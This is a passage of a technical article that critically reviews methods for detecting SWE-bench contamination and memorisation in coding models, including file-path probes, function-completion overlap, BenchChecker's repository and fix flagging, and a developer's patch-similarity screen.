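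Song reports that the method separated contaminated issues from the others perfectly, with p ≈ 0.012. But Song changed the groups after seeing the results. The original suspects were the three examples that OpenAI had published. One of them, astropy-13236, scored only 0.509, so Song moved it to the uncontaminated group and called its earlier label a false positive. Song also moved astropy-7606, originally chosen for its faulty tests, to the contaminated group. These changes put the three highest scores in one group and the six lowest in the other, which guaranteed perfect separation. With the original groups, the same statistical test gives p ≈ 0.048.

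Song's reported error rate of one in three is therefore the share of earlier labels that differed from the method's results. Nobody can calculate the method's own error rate from these data, because nobody knows for certain which fixes were in the model's training data. Song acknowledges that the study covers only nine issues and one model, and that the check for written analysis was evaluated on the same data used to detect contamination.

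The two highest scores also have a simpler explanation, which is that the issue reports suggested fixes. Augustin's report for django-11451, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, included the function's code and proposed the exact two lines that Django later added. Grosse's report for django-11099 suggested nearly the right pattern. A model with no memory of either fix could copy these suggestions, and would probably do so quickly and in the same way every time. The model's patches for django-11099 differed slightly from the gold patch, with a similarity of 0.911. Copying Grosse's suggestion would cause a small difference like this, but so would other changes.

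The controls don't rule this out. Song chose control issues that fewer than half of publicly ranked systems solved, so they differed from the two Django issues in difficulty as well as in suspected contamination. A fairer control would be a fresh issue whose text also contains the fix.

### A parameter the issue did not name

A benchmark test sometimes requires a detail that the issue text leaves out. A model that supplies the detail anyway may have memorised it, in which case memorisation would affect the score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and gave django-14725 as an example.

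The task concerns formsets, which let users edit several database records on one web page. Graham, in *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, asked for a way to stop these pages from adding records. The tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that his description does not name. GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning, recalled an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and noted that the code might be older. The parameter appears in the Django 4.1 release notes, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from them. The model could also have learned the name from later comments on Graham's ticket, the manual or the code.

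This is a borderline case because the model used knowledge of Django's later history, and somebody who uses a recent version could know about `edit_only` without reading the ticket. But the parameter is the fix for this issue and wouldn't help with a bug nobody has fixed yet, so recalling it counts as instance-specific memorisation.

It is less clear that GPT-5.2 needed the memory. Graham's description asks for an "edit only" view, and a Python programmer could easily turn that phrase into `edit_only`. But other names were reasonable too. After Django accepted the change, Matthias Kestenholz commented on the ticket that `can_add` might fit Django's existing names better. A tester could reword the description without the phrase and run the task again. If GPT-5.2 still chose `edit_only` every time, while models with earlier training cutoffs chose other names, it would be hard to argue that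 GPT-5.2 had guessed the name.

### From recall to the benchmark score

Recall shows that a model saw a fix, but it doesn't show that the model's score depended on it. *Data Contamination* (2022) tested this by training small language models on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test examples. It measured how well the models recalled those labels and how much better they did on the seen examples than on unseen ones. Models that recalled the labels well did not always do better on the seen examples.

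Chen and colleagues' results suggest the same for SWE-bench. GPT-5.1 resolved 44.6% of Verified tasks but showed recall on more than 65%, so it must have failed at least 20% of the tasks despite recalling something about them. For many of these, it may have recalled only a file name.

The best evidence that memory affects scores comes from tasks that seem impossible to solve from the issue alone. Software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). For example, one test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions.

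Claude Opus 5 fails only 15 Verified tasks in Vals AI's ranking, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. As with the tasks that Epoch AI believes contain errors, the model may have remembered the accepted fixes or guessed the missing details, perhaps from the project's naming conventions. Testing it on new issues with similar faults would help show which, because a model could pass those only by inference or luck.

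A model may have seen a fix even if it can't recall it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found no extractable text from many books that were known to be in the models' training data. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B can give a memorised passage a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, which is higher than for comparable unseen text but far too low for the passage ever to appear in practice. A model might likewise remember a fix too faintly to reproduce it when asked, but the memory could still help it choose between two possible repairs. Testers therefore shouldn't treat the issues that a model fails to recall as a clean benchmark.

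These tests also can't measure repository-level bias without a control set. A model that knows Django well will be better at continuing its code and naming its files, whether or not it remembers a particular fix. A tester could separate the two effects by running the same probe on published issues (Set A), fresh issues from the same repositories (Set B) and fresh issues from held-out repositories (Set E). Suppose the model answers 30%, 12% and 5% correctly, respectively. If the answers are about equally easy to guess in all three sets, the 18-point gap between A and B estimates the effect of remembering fixes, and the 7-point gap between B and E estimates the effect of knowing the repository.

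## Locating bugs without the code, across old, new and outside issues

Most of the recall tests described so far lack a comparison with issues the model could not have seen. Liang and colleagues came closer by running the same two tests on old issues, newer issues and issues from other projects. In one test the model names a file that needs fixing, and in the other it writes out functions that the researchers have deleted.

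### Naming the file

The file-path test gives a model the repository name and issue text, but no code or list of files, and asks for the path of one file that needs to change. The answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the path of one of the files changed by the gold patch.

Liang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models (two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and four from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus). The newest came out in May 2025, so all ten are well behind today's best models.

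A model that neither remembers the issue nor knows the project may still guess the right file from the issue's wording, because programmers usually name files after what the code does. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose the file to fix from 100 candidates, using only the issue text and the file paths. Its first choice was right 55.7% of the time on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time when they replaced the paths with meaningless codes. The codes would also prevent a model from recognising a path it remembered, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the correct answers were guesses. In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for locations from the issue text alone. Their test flagged 34 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, but they caution that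 exposure to the issue, repository conventions and inference from the text can all lead to a correct location.

Some issues reveal the answer by including the file path, for example in an error message. Liang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on only the issues that contain no file path or import statement. This filter keeps issues that name classes or functions, and a mention of `RidgeClassifierCV` would still point a model that knows scikit-learn towards `ridge.py`.

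### Six groups of issues

The averages below cover all ten models and come from the labels on the bars of the paper's charts.

| Issues | Number | Number without a path | Accuracy on all | Accuracy on those without a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 365 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench issues | 200 | 158 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from SWE-bench repositories | 217 | 160 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
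| Issues from seven popular outside repositories | 245 | 182 | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| RefactorBench | 39 | 38 | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| SWE-bench C# | 75 | 64 | 25.1% | 12.1% |

The first two groups are published benchmark issues (Set A). The newer issues approximate Set B (fresh issues from the same repositories), and the outside issues approximate Set C (older issues from other repositories that the models probably saw in training).

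Results on RefactorBench and the C# set reveal little about memorisation because these sets differ from the others in too many ways. RefactorBench tasks involve reorganising code across several files rather than fixing a bug, and their instructions average about 15 tokens, compared with about 450 for a Verified issue. The C# tasks resemble SWE-bench tasks in length and repository size, but the language and its conventions for naming and arranging files are different.

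### Most of the drop comes with newer issues

On issues without a path, average accuracy is 21.1 points lower on the outside repositories than on Verified. Most of that drop, 19.5 points, already appears on newer issues from the benchmark's own repositories. With all issues included, accuracy falls by 17 points from Verified to the newer issues, then rises by 0.4 points on the outside repositories.

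When issues don't include a path, all ten models score 16 to 24 points lower on the newer issues than on Verified. The change from the newer issues to the outside ones is less consistent, with six models losing 2 to 9 points and four gaining 1 to 5.

This pattern looks more like an instance effect than repository-level bias. Liang and colleagues inferred both, and called the drop on outside repositories the more significant of the two. However, they compared the outside repositories with Verified, so the issues may differ in age as well as project.

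The repository effect also looks larger in the text of their paper than in its charts. The text puts accuracy at 50–68% on the newer issues and below 53% on outside repositories, while the charts show 43–59% and 46–56%. The 53% limit may be left over from a June 2025 draft, which took its outside issues only from pandas and PyTorch and showed 38–53% for them. The paper also mentions drops of up to 47 points on outside repositories, which matches o3-mini's fall from 68% on Verified to 21% on C#, but that comparison changes the programming language as well as the repository.

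Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the Verified and newer issues, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest repository effect. With 365 Verified issues and 160 newer ones, the margin of error on the difference for a single model is roughly 9 points either way. For the difference between newer and outside issues, it is about 10 points. Averaging over ten models narrows these margins only a little, because all ten answered the same questions. The 1.6-point difference observed between newer and outside issues is therefore compatible with a true advantage of 5 or even 10 points in the benchmark's repositories.

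Models did almost as well on the other SWE-bench issues as on Verified, and the difference of 1.7 points is too small to interpret. Liang and colleagues suggest that models have had more exposure to Verified because people use it most, but any such effect barely shows here. Of the two groups, only Verified was screened for clear issue texts, so the similar scores suggest that this screening doesn't explain why models do so much worse on newer issues.

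### What else could explain it

The bugs in newer issues may simply be harder to locate. Issues that mention a path offer a rough check, since a model can often copy the answer from the text. The averages imply that the models got about 90% of such issues right on Verified, 88% in the outside repositories and 81% among the newer issues. Memory should matter little when the text contains the answer, so the lower figure for newer issues may mean that they are harder for some other reason. That figure is based on only 57 issues, though, and the difference could be chance.

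Outdated knowledge of a repository could also lower the score. If the maintainers have since moved or renamed a file, a model that knows the old layout will give a path that no longer exists, which the test will count as wrong. The mix of projects may also affect the score, because the newer issues in the June draft came from only Django, SymPy and scikit-learn, while Verified draws on all 12 repositories.

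The drop from Verified could also understate how much memory helps, because some models may have seen the newer issues in training. Liang and colleagues chose issues that postdate the benchmark, which appeared in October 2023, but they did not set a separate date for each model. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports that the Claude 4 models trained on data up to March 2025, so they could have seen some of the newer issues and their fixes.

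From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, accuracy on issues without a path rose by 16 points on both sets, from 31% to 47% on the newer issues and from 50% to 66% on Verified. The file-path test therefore gives no sign of the growing memorisation that Liang and colleagues inferred from prefix completion. The later models may have become better at naming files in general, or they may have seen more of both sets.

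The near-tie between newer and outside issues could also hide an advantage from familiarity, if the model remembers fixes from the outside projects. The first imaginary model had a 2-point advantage in the benchmark's repositories but still scored lower on fresh issues from them (Set B) than on old issues from elsewhere (Set C).

This is plausible for the June draft, which used very old outside issues, but the final version doesn't give dates for its outside issues. The study also has no fresh issues from the outside repositories (Set D) and no held-out repositories (Set E). Its results are therefore good evidence that models do better on published SWE-bench issues than on later ones from the same projects, but only weak evidence about the size of any repository effect.

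### Writing the missing functions

For the second test, Liang and colleagues took issues whose fixes change only functions, deleted those functions from the file as it stood before the fix, and gave the model the rest of the file, the issue text and the names of the missing functions. The model had to write each missing function in full. They ran this test on eight models, leaving out o3 and o4-mini because of the cost.

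They scored the answers by the overlap in sequences of five tokens:

> five-token overlap = five-token sequences in the model's function that also appear in the gold patch's version ÷ all five-token sequences in the model's function

A sequence that the model repeats counts only as often as it appears in the gold version. The model's own output is in the denominator, so a model that adds long comments will score lower even if its code matches.

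| Issues | Claude 4 Opus | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% | 16.8% |
| Other SWE-bench issues | 28.7% | 14.8% |
| Newer issues from SWE-bench repositories | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Outside repositories | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| RefactorBench | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| SWE-bench C# | 16.4% | 12.7% |

Claude 4 Opus has the highest overlap of the eight models. Its overlap falls by 16.7 points from Verified to the newer issues, and by another 4.3 points from the newer issues to the outside repositories. The averages follow the same pattern with smaller drops, and seven of the eight models have a slightly higher overlap on newer issues than on outside ones. These results allow for a slightly larger repository effect than the file-path test does, but most of the drop is again between Verified and the newer issues.

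Liang and colleagues interpret this result differently from the file-path result. Here they point out that models score about as low on the newer issues as on the external ones, and conclude that models have memorised the benchmark's solutions rather than become familiar with its repositories. The same reasoning would apply to the file-path averages, which follow almost the same pattern.

Growing memorisation across the Claude models is also easier to see in this test. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the overlap rose by 19.9 points on Verified (from 15.0% to 34.9%) but by only 8.4 points on the newer issues (from 9.8% to 18.2%). Better programming alone would explain this only if it helped much more with old functions than with new ones.

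The overlap score does not measure memory alone, however. The researchers argue that matching five tokens in a row by accident is improbable, but code is full of stock phrases, and some languages have more of them than others. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both had their highest overlap on C#, at 11.5% and 9.8%, compared with 8.3% and 3.6% on Verified. This is weak evidence that they had memorised the C# fixes best, particularly as o3-mini named the right file for only 7% of the C# issues without a path. It did so for 60% of such issues on Verified, so a model can often name the right file there and still write functions that share little text with the accepted ones.

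A further check is to compare the model's function with the code both before and after the fix. A bug fix often changes only a line or two of a function, so the two versions are mostly identical. A model that had memorised only the old function, from years of earlier releases, would still produce code that overlaps heavily with the fixed version.

On Verified, Claude 4 Opus's output matched about 29% of the buggy code and 35% of the fixed code, a difference of 6.2 points. Most of what looked like recall of the solution was text that both versions share. Knowing that text is closer to knowing the repository than to memorising the issue, because it would help with any other bug in the same function.

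The 6.2-point difference is better evidence about the fix itself, but it also needs a comparison, because a model that solves the problem from the issue will also write something closer to the fixed code. The two overlaps differed by only 2.0 points on the newer issues and 2.3 in the outside repositories. We would expect the larger difference on Verified if Claude 4 Opus remembered some of the benchmark's fixes. None of the OpenAI models showed a difference of more than 2.4 points on Verified, so this sign of memory comes mainly from the Claude models.

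### The same question on three benchmarks

Prathifkumar and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find the buggy files without seeing the code. They compared Verified with two other sources of Python issues, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. BeetleBox is a large collection of bugs for testing bug-location tools. They took 100 issues from each of five of its projects (Ansible, Apache Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain), read them by hand and replaced the vague ones. SWE-rebench is regularly updated with recent issues, and they used its batches for January 2025 (109 issues) and September 2025 (50 issues).

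The models could name several files, and the researchers scored each answer in two ways: whether it included every file that the real fix changed, and whether it included at least one. Neither score penalises wrong extra guesses. They ran everything twice, first with only the issue text and then with a list of the repository's file paths added. The results for Claude 3.5 were:

| Model's input and scoring | Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, September 2025 |
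|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only, every file required | 65% | 12.2% | 17.4% | 12% |
| Issue only, at least one file | 72.8% | 43% | 34.9% | 34% |
| Issue and paths, every file required | 76% | 21% | 43.1% | 28% |
| Issue and paths, at least one file | 83.6% | 68.6% | 87.2% | 74% |

The top row shows the largest gap, with Claude 3.5 more than five times as successful on Verified as on BeetleBox. Prathifkumar and colleagues consider it hard to explain why a model could find all the files only in a popular benchmark, and conclude that the benchmark's tasks have probably leaked into the training data. In the bottom row, however, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January 2025 issues than on Verified, and Claude 3.7 scored about the same on both (81.7% on the January issues and 82.4% on Verified). These results contradict the paper's claim that results on Verified are always significantly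 better.

### How the number of files changes the gap

Requiring a model to name every changed file is a much harder test when fixes change more files. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of naming each file that a fix changes, and that these chances are independent. With the same skill throughout, it gets full marks on 50% of fixes that change one file, 25% of those that change two and 12.5% of those that change three.

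More than 80% of Verified tasks need changes to only one file, according to earlier work cited in *RepoMirage* (2026), a study of how coding agents use the rest of a repository. Fixes that change more than one file are much more common in the other two sources, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench, judging by the scores of Prathifkumar and colleagues. If a model names at least one of the right files but not all of them, the fix must change more than one. With paths shown, Claude 3.5 did this on 47.6% of BeetleBox issues (68.6% minus 21%) and 44% of the January SWE-rebench issues, and Claude 3.7 did it on 48% of the September batch. At least that share of the fixes must therefore change more than one file, compared with less than 20% on Verified. *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a separate sample of 300 recent SWE-rebench issues, where the average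 fix changed 1.86 existing files.

The number of files each fix changes can't easily explain the whole gap. Claude 3.5 was right on 65% of Verified issues overall, so even if it found every file in all the larger fixes, it must have been right on at least 56% of the single-file ones. On BeetleBox it gave complete answers for 12.2% of the issues. If half of BeetleBox's fixes changed a single file, it was right on at most 24% of those. It could have reached 56% on single-file fixes only if they made up no more than about 22% of BeetleBox's total.

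Asking for at least one file also biases the comparison, but in the other direction. The imaginary model with a 50% chance per file would find at least one file in 75% of two-file fixes and 87.5% of three-file fixes. This raises scores on BeetleBox and SWE-rebench more than on Verified, so the remaining gap between 72.8% on Verified and 43% or less elsewhere could be too small, while the gap in the top row is too large. Comparing only the single-file fixes in each source would avoid both problems.

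### What showing the file list reveals

The list of paths gives a model much of the layout knowledge it would otherwise need from training. Adding the list raised Claude 3.5's success at finding at least one file by 11 points on Verified, 26 on BeetleBox and 52 on the January SWE-rebench issues. Without the list, the model seems to have struggled on SWE-rebench mainly because it didn't know the file names, since it usually picked a correct file once it could see them.

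This points towards repository-level bias, which Liang and colleagues' averages hardly showed. The choice of outside projects may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues used seven popular repositories, whereas the version of SWE-rebench that Yang and colleagues used had 860 tasks from 413 repositories, many of which must be less familiar to a model than Django or PyTorch.

But the list can also help a model that partly remembers a fix recognise the right file, and Prathifkumar and colleagues did not test newer issues from the Verified repositories (Set B). Without that group, their data can't support the stronger claim that the benchmark's own tasks leaked, because memory of the issues and familiarity with the projects would both produce a high score on Verified and a low one elsewhere. The SWE-rebench issues postdate the November 2024 cutoff that the researchers give for the older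 Claude models, so they come close to fresh issues from outside repositories (Set D). But the drop from BeetleBox to SWE-rebench can't replace the drop that Liang and colleagues did not measure, because the two sources use different repositories.

The results also make it hard to accept the researchers' description of the task as close to "logically impossible". Given only the issue text, the two models found at least one correct file for 30% to 39% of the SWE-rebench issues. Anyone who treats a correct path as proof of memory would be wrong about a large share of these issues.

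### From finding the file to fixing the bug

A 20-point advantage in naming files need not produce an equal advantage in resolve rate, because in a normal SWE-bench run the model can search the repository for a file whose path it doesn't remember. *RepoMirage* reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it resolved. Memory of the path could explain this, but so could an informative issue text or a successful search.

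Yang and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how much knowing the right files helps more recent models. They gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 a list of paths for each of their 300 recent issues, let the model choose which files to read, and had it write a single patch. GPT-5.6 resolved 43.7% of the issues and Opus 5 resolved 46.7%. When the researchers instead supplied the files that the gold patch changes, GPT-5.6 rose by 5.6 points to 49.3%, while Opus 5 did not improve, resolving 46.3%.

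Without seeing any code, the two models resolved 8.7% and 13.0% of the issues. So current models can sometimes write a passing patch this way, even for recent bugs, but they usually need to read the code. If they can find most of the right files themselves, a memorised path will mostly save them time. Memorised changes to the code could still matter much more, and the file-path test doesn't measure that.

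## Removing suspect issues and scoring again

If remembered code changes raise a model's score, the model should resolve a larger share of the benchmark issues whose fixes it saw in training than of the rest. Testers can check this with existing results by removing the issues whose fixes the model probably saw and recalculating the resolve rate.

Both groups of issues come from the benchmark's own repositories, so knowing those projects should help with both. A lower score on the remaining issues therefore suggests instance-specific memorisation, as long as those issues aren't harder for some other reason. The method can't measure repository-level bias, because all the issues belong to Set A (published benchmark issues) and the model never works on unfamiliar code.

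The main difficulty is deciding which issues to flag. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched the code's history for the fixes. Other testers compare models' patches with the gold patches.

### Detecting the repository

BenchChecker first tests whether the model trained on a repository, then checks whether the fix was still in that repository at the model's training cutoff. Wu and colleagues reason that model developers collect recent copies of repositories, so a fix that survived until the cutoff was probably in the training data. The method needs only a model's output text, so it works on commercial models whose internal probabilities outsiders can't see.

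In the first stage, the model receives the beginning of a code snippet and must continue it with a particular word. The snippet must appear more than once in the repository, because models memorise repeated text more readily. The word must be rare in other repositories, which rules out stock phrases. It must also be hard to guess from the code before it. To check this, the researchers used a language model with half a billion parameters, too small to have memorised much, and kept words that it predicted badly.

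The model answers each query many times, and a single exact match counts as a hit. Some hits will be lucky guesses, so the researchers calculate how surprising the total would be if the model had never seen the repository:

> p = Σ (for i from k to n) C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i)

Here n is the number of queries, k is the number of hits, P₀ is the chance of a hit in an unseen repository, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n. Suppose a tester asks 10 queries and P₀ is 0.1, so luck alone typically gives one hit. At the usual 0.05 level, the tester can reject luck with four hits (p ≈ 0.013) but not with three (p ≈ 0.07).

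The best value of P₀ was about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, whose code is more regular and easier to guess. In practice, hits on rarer and less predictable words also count for more. The formula treats the queries as fully independent, but a model that works out a project's naming habits can guess several words at once, which would make p too small. Removing near-identical queries reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

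All three conditions matter. With all of them, the test detected every SWE-bench Verified repository in the training data of StarCoder, an open model, with no false alarms. Without the repetition condition, it detected only 43% of them. Allowing common words raised false alarms to 49%, and allowing words that could be guessed from the preceding code raised them to 32%.

### Looking for the fix

The second stage searches for the gold patch in the last version of the repository before the training cutoff, without querying the model. The software first strips out comments and formatting differences, then finds the function that the patch changed and matches each block of the patch to the later code. A second program scores how similar the matched code is. If every block scores above 0.7, the issue is flagged as contaminated.

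Maintainers sometimes rewrite a fix without changing what it does, so when the similarity scores are inconclusive, the researchers put the later code into the old, buggy version in place of the gold patch and run the benchmark's tests. They flag the issue if the tests pass.

The gold patch for astropy-12907 is a simple case. It changes one value in one line, from `1` to `right`, and the method flags the issue because that line was still in the later code. A fix in Jackson, a Java library for reading data files, is harder to detect. The maintainers later moved its security check into a separate class and left only a short call to that class in the original file, so the similarity search finds the call but not the check.

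A flag indicates contamination, meaning the fix was probably in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model can recall the fix. Two models with the same cutoff and the same repositories in their training data will have identical flags, even if one has memorised more fixes than the other.

An issue without a flag isn't necessarily clean. The training data may include older copies of the repository from before the maintainers rewrote the fix. Wu and colleagues found about 3% of Verified fixes in such older copies in a public training set, although the latest code no longer contained them. They acknowledge that the method ignores issue reports and discussions. Models could also have learned fixes from SWE-bench's own data file. If models learned many unflagged fixes from such sources, comparing the two groups will underestimate the effect of memory.

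### How well the flags match known training data

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three open models, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2. They used The Stack v2, a public collection of code with a cutoff of September 2023, as the models' known training data. They report an AUC of about 0.9 across six bug-fixing benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen exposed fix gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unexposed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.945, and the method caught 97.9% of the exposed fixes while wrongly flagging 9.0% of the others. Four older methods that rely on a model's internal probabilities mostly had AUCs close to 0.5.

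This validation is less thorough than it appears from its use of three models and six benchmarks. The papers that introduced StarCoder and CodeGen2 came out in May 2023, four months before the collection's cutoff, so neither model can have trained on all of it. The second stage also produces the same result for every model with the same cutoff, so its three sets of results count as only one. The StarCoder2 results are the most reliable.

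To measure false alarms in the first stage, the researchers added 100 repositories per language, all created after September 2023. Reused code caused 90.3% of the false alarms. For example, one new project had copied template code for business applications. The model had never seen that repository, but it completed rare names such as `AuthorizationScope` because it had seen much of the code elsewhere.

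The researchers found the same problem in RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark. They took 580 repositories created between October and December 2023, almost all of them after the reported cutoffs of the three models they tested. The first stage still flagged 68 to 82 repositories per model, or 12% to 14%. One of these combined several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. Chance alone could account for up to 29 flags at the 0.05 level, so some of the others may be false alarms. Even so, a recent creation date doesn't prove that a repository's code is new, and anyone assembling held-out repositories (Set E) also needs to check them for copied code.

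The models' exact-match rate on RepoBench was up to 60% higher in the flagged repositories than in the others. This may reflect repository-level bias, but the comparison is partly circular because the flag and the benchmark both measure how well a model completes a repository's code. If that code is very predictable, a model could score high on both without having seen the repository in training.

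### Scores on flagged and unflagged issues

Wu and colleagues then applied the method to 123 submissions on the October 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. A submission combines a model with the software that lets it search files and run commands. If a developer had not published a model's training cutoff, the researchers assumed it was three months before the model's release.

The first stage detected all 12 repositories in every closed model analysed. This is unsurprising for such popular projects, but it means that each model has seen the repositories behind both the flagged and the unflagged issues. The mix of projects can still differ between the two groups. If more of the unflagged issues come from SymPy, for instance, and SymPy's bugs are harder, the comparison will be unfair.

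Removing the flagged issues left 174 of the 500 for eight of the top ten submissions, and 149 for the two that used GPT-5. The ten submissions' resolve rates fell by 5.2% to 11.8% in relative terms. On tasks that reviewers had rated at 1–4 hours of work, they fell by 20.0% to 28.6%, but only 42 tasks had that rating, and 21 to 25 of them remained after the removal.

These percentages compare the unflagged issues with the whole benchmark, which includes them. Comparing the unflagged issues with the flagged ones is more informative. The top entry, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed model running in an agent called TRAE, resolved 394 of the 500 issues (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 unflagged ones (74.7%), so it resolved 264 of the 326 flagged ones (81.0%). The gap between the two groups is 6.3 points, while the score fell by 4.1 points after filtering.

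### Were the unflagged issues harder?

The top entry's results look quite different once we separate them by the reviewers' estimates of how long each fix would take:

| Estimated time | Flagged issues resolved | Unflagged issues resolved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 121 of 137 (88.3%) | 48 of 57 (84.2%) | 4.1 |
| 15–60 minutes | 132 of 170 (77.6%) | 73 of 91 (80.2%) | −2.6 |
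| 1–4 hours | 10 of 17 (58.8%) | 9 of 25 (36.0%) | 22.8 |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | – |
| All | 264 of 326 (81.0%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) | 6.3 |

Tasks of 1–4 hours make up 14% of the unflagged issues but 5% of the flagged ones. This alone would lower the score on the unflagged group. If we weight the time bands in both groups by their share of the 500 issues, the gap shrinks from 6.3 points to about 2.5. Across all ten submissions, the same adjustment reduces the average gap from 9.7 points to 5.4.

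The flagging method helps explain the imbalance. An issue usually gets a flag only if every block of its fix survives, and larger fixes have more blocks that somebody might later rewrite. If each block independently has a 90% chance of surviving until the cutoff, a one-block fix survives intact 90% of the time, but a five-block fix only 59%. Maintainers may also be more likely to revise code that was difficult to get right. Both effects could make unflagged issues harder even within a single time band, and the adjustment wouldn't correct for that.

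Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. The 22.8-point gap on the 1–4 hour tasks would fit that conclusion, but its margin of error is about 30 points either way. All ten submissions show a gap in the same direction, but they were run on the same 42 tasks, and seven used Claude 4 models.

The researchers also examined issues that all ten submissions resolved or all ten failed. All ten resolved 61 unflagged issues. The fixes for 49 of these changed a single file, and 21 of the reports contained hints at the solution. One was a request for Flask, a web framework, to raise a `ValueError` when somebody gives a component an empty name, which is what the gold patch does. All ten failed on 25 other unflagged issues. None of those reports contained a hint, and 15 of the issues required changes to several files. The wording of the report and the size of the fix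 therefore strongly affect success, so a fair comparison would match the groups on both.

Systems exposed to a fix also did not always produce it. All ten submissions failed on 30 flagged issues, most often because the system changed the wrong code, which happened in 16 of them. In django-14792, the gold patch changes one line in a function that returns the name of a time zone. The top entry instead rewrote a different function in Django's PostgreSQL code.

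To help settle how much difficulty matters, a tester could score a model that had seen neither group of fixes, such as one trained only on code from before them. If that model also did 5 points worse on the unflagged issues, the gap for newer models would probably come from difficulty. If it did equally well on both groups, memory would be a much better explanation.

### Why the effect seems to shrink

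Wu and colleagues report that the relative drop fell from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed in 2025. They take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. Comparing the flagged and unflagged groups directly gives a less dramatic trend:

| Model | Released | Relative drop after filtering | Flagged | Unflagged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 42.5% | 25.8% | 12.9% | 12.9 |
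| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 29.4% | 52.0% | 33.3% | 18.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 17.6% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 15.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 13.7% | 71.9% | 58.9% | 13.0 |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 5.2% | 81.0% | 74.7% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10.3% | 74.9% | 64.4% | 10.5 |

GPT-4 and o3 have almost the same gap in points, but the relative drop is three times as large for GPT-4 because it resolved far fewer issues in total. The gap has narrowed since 2024, but GPT-5's gap is only about 2 points smaller than GPT-4's.

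Better generalisation could explain the recent narrowing of the gap, or differences in difficulty may matter less to a model that resolves nearly everything. A gap is still possible even for today's best models. Claude Opus 5 fails on only 15 of the 500 issues, but if all 15 were among the 174 unflagged ones, its gap would be 8.6 points.

The falls were larger on the 128 Java issues that Wu and colleagues used from Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark. The top ten submissions lost between 9.9% and 55.9% of their resolve rates. The largest fall was for Llama 4, which went from resolving 20 of 128 issues to 4 of 58, but with numbers this small, one or two issues make a large difference.

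### Anthropic's memorisation screen

Developers can also flag issues by examining the patches that their models write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such a screen for SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Another Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that Mythos Preview had memorised the solution. It is instructed to look for signs such as identical code where other approaches exist, and to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flags patches that repeat large parts of the gold patch's comments, since two people who fix the same bug rarely describe it in the same words.

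Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by every model in the comparison. If any attempt at an issue looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that issue for all the models. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then ended with a patch that contained exactly the same helper functions as the gold patch.

The company repeated the calculation with every threshold from 0 to 1. At its reference threshold of 0.7, which it chose to catch as many memorised solutions as possible, the screen removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. The leads before filtering were:

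| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |

Mythos Preview therefore kept a lead of at least 6 points on all three. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and says the model also did better on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data.

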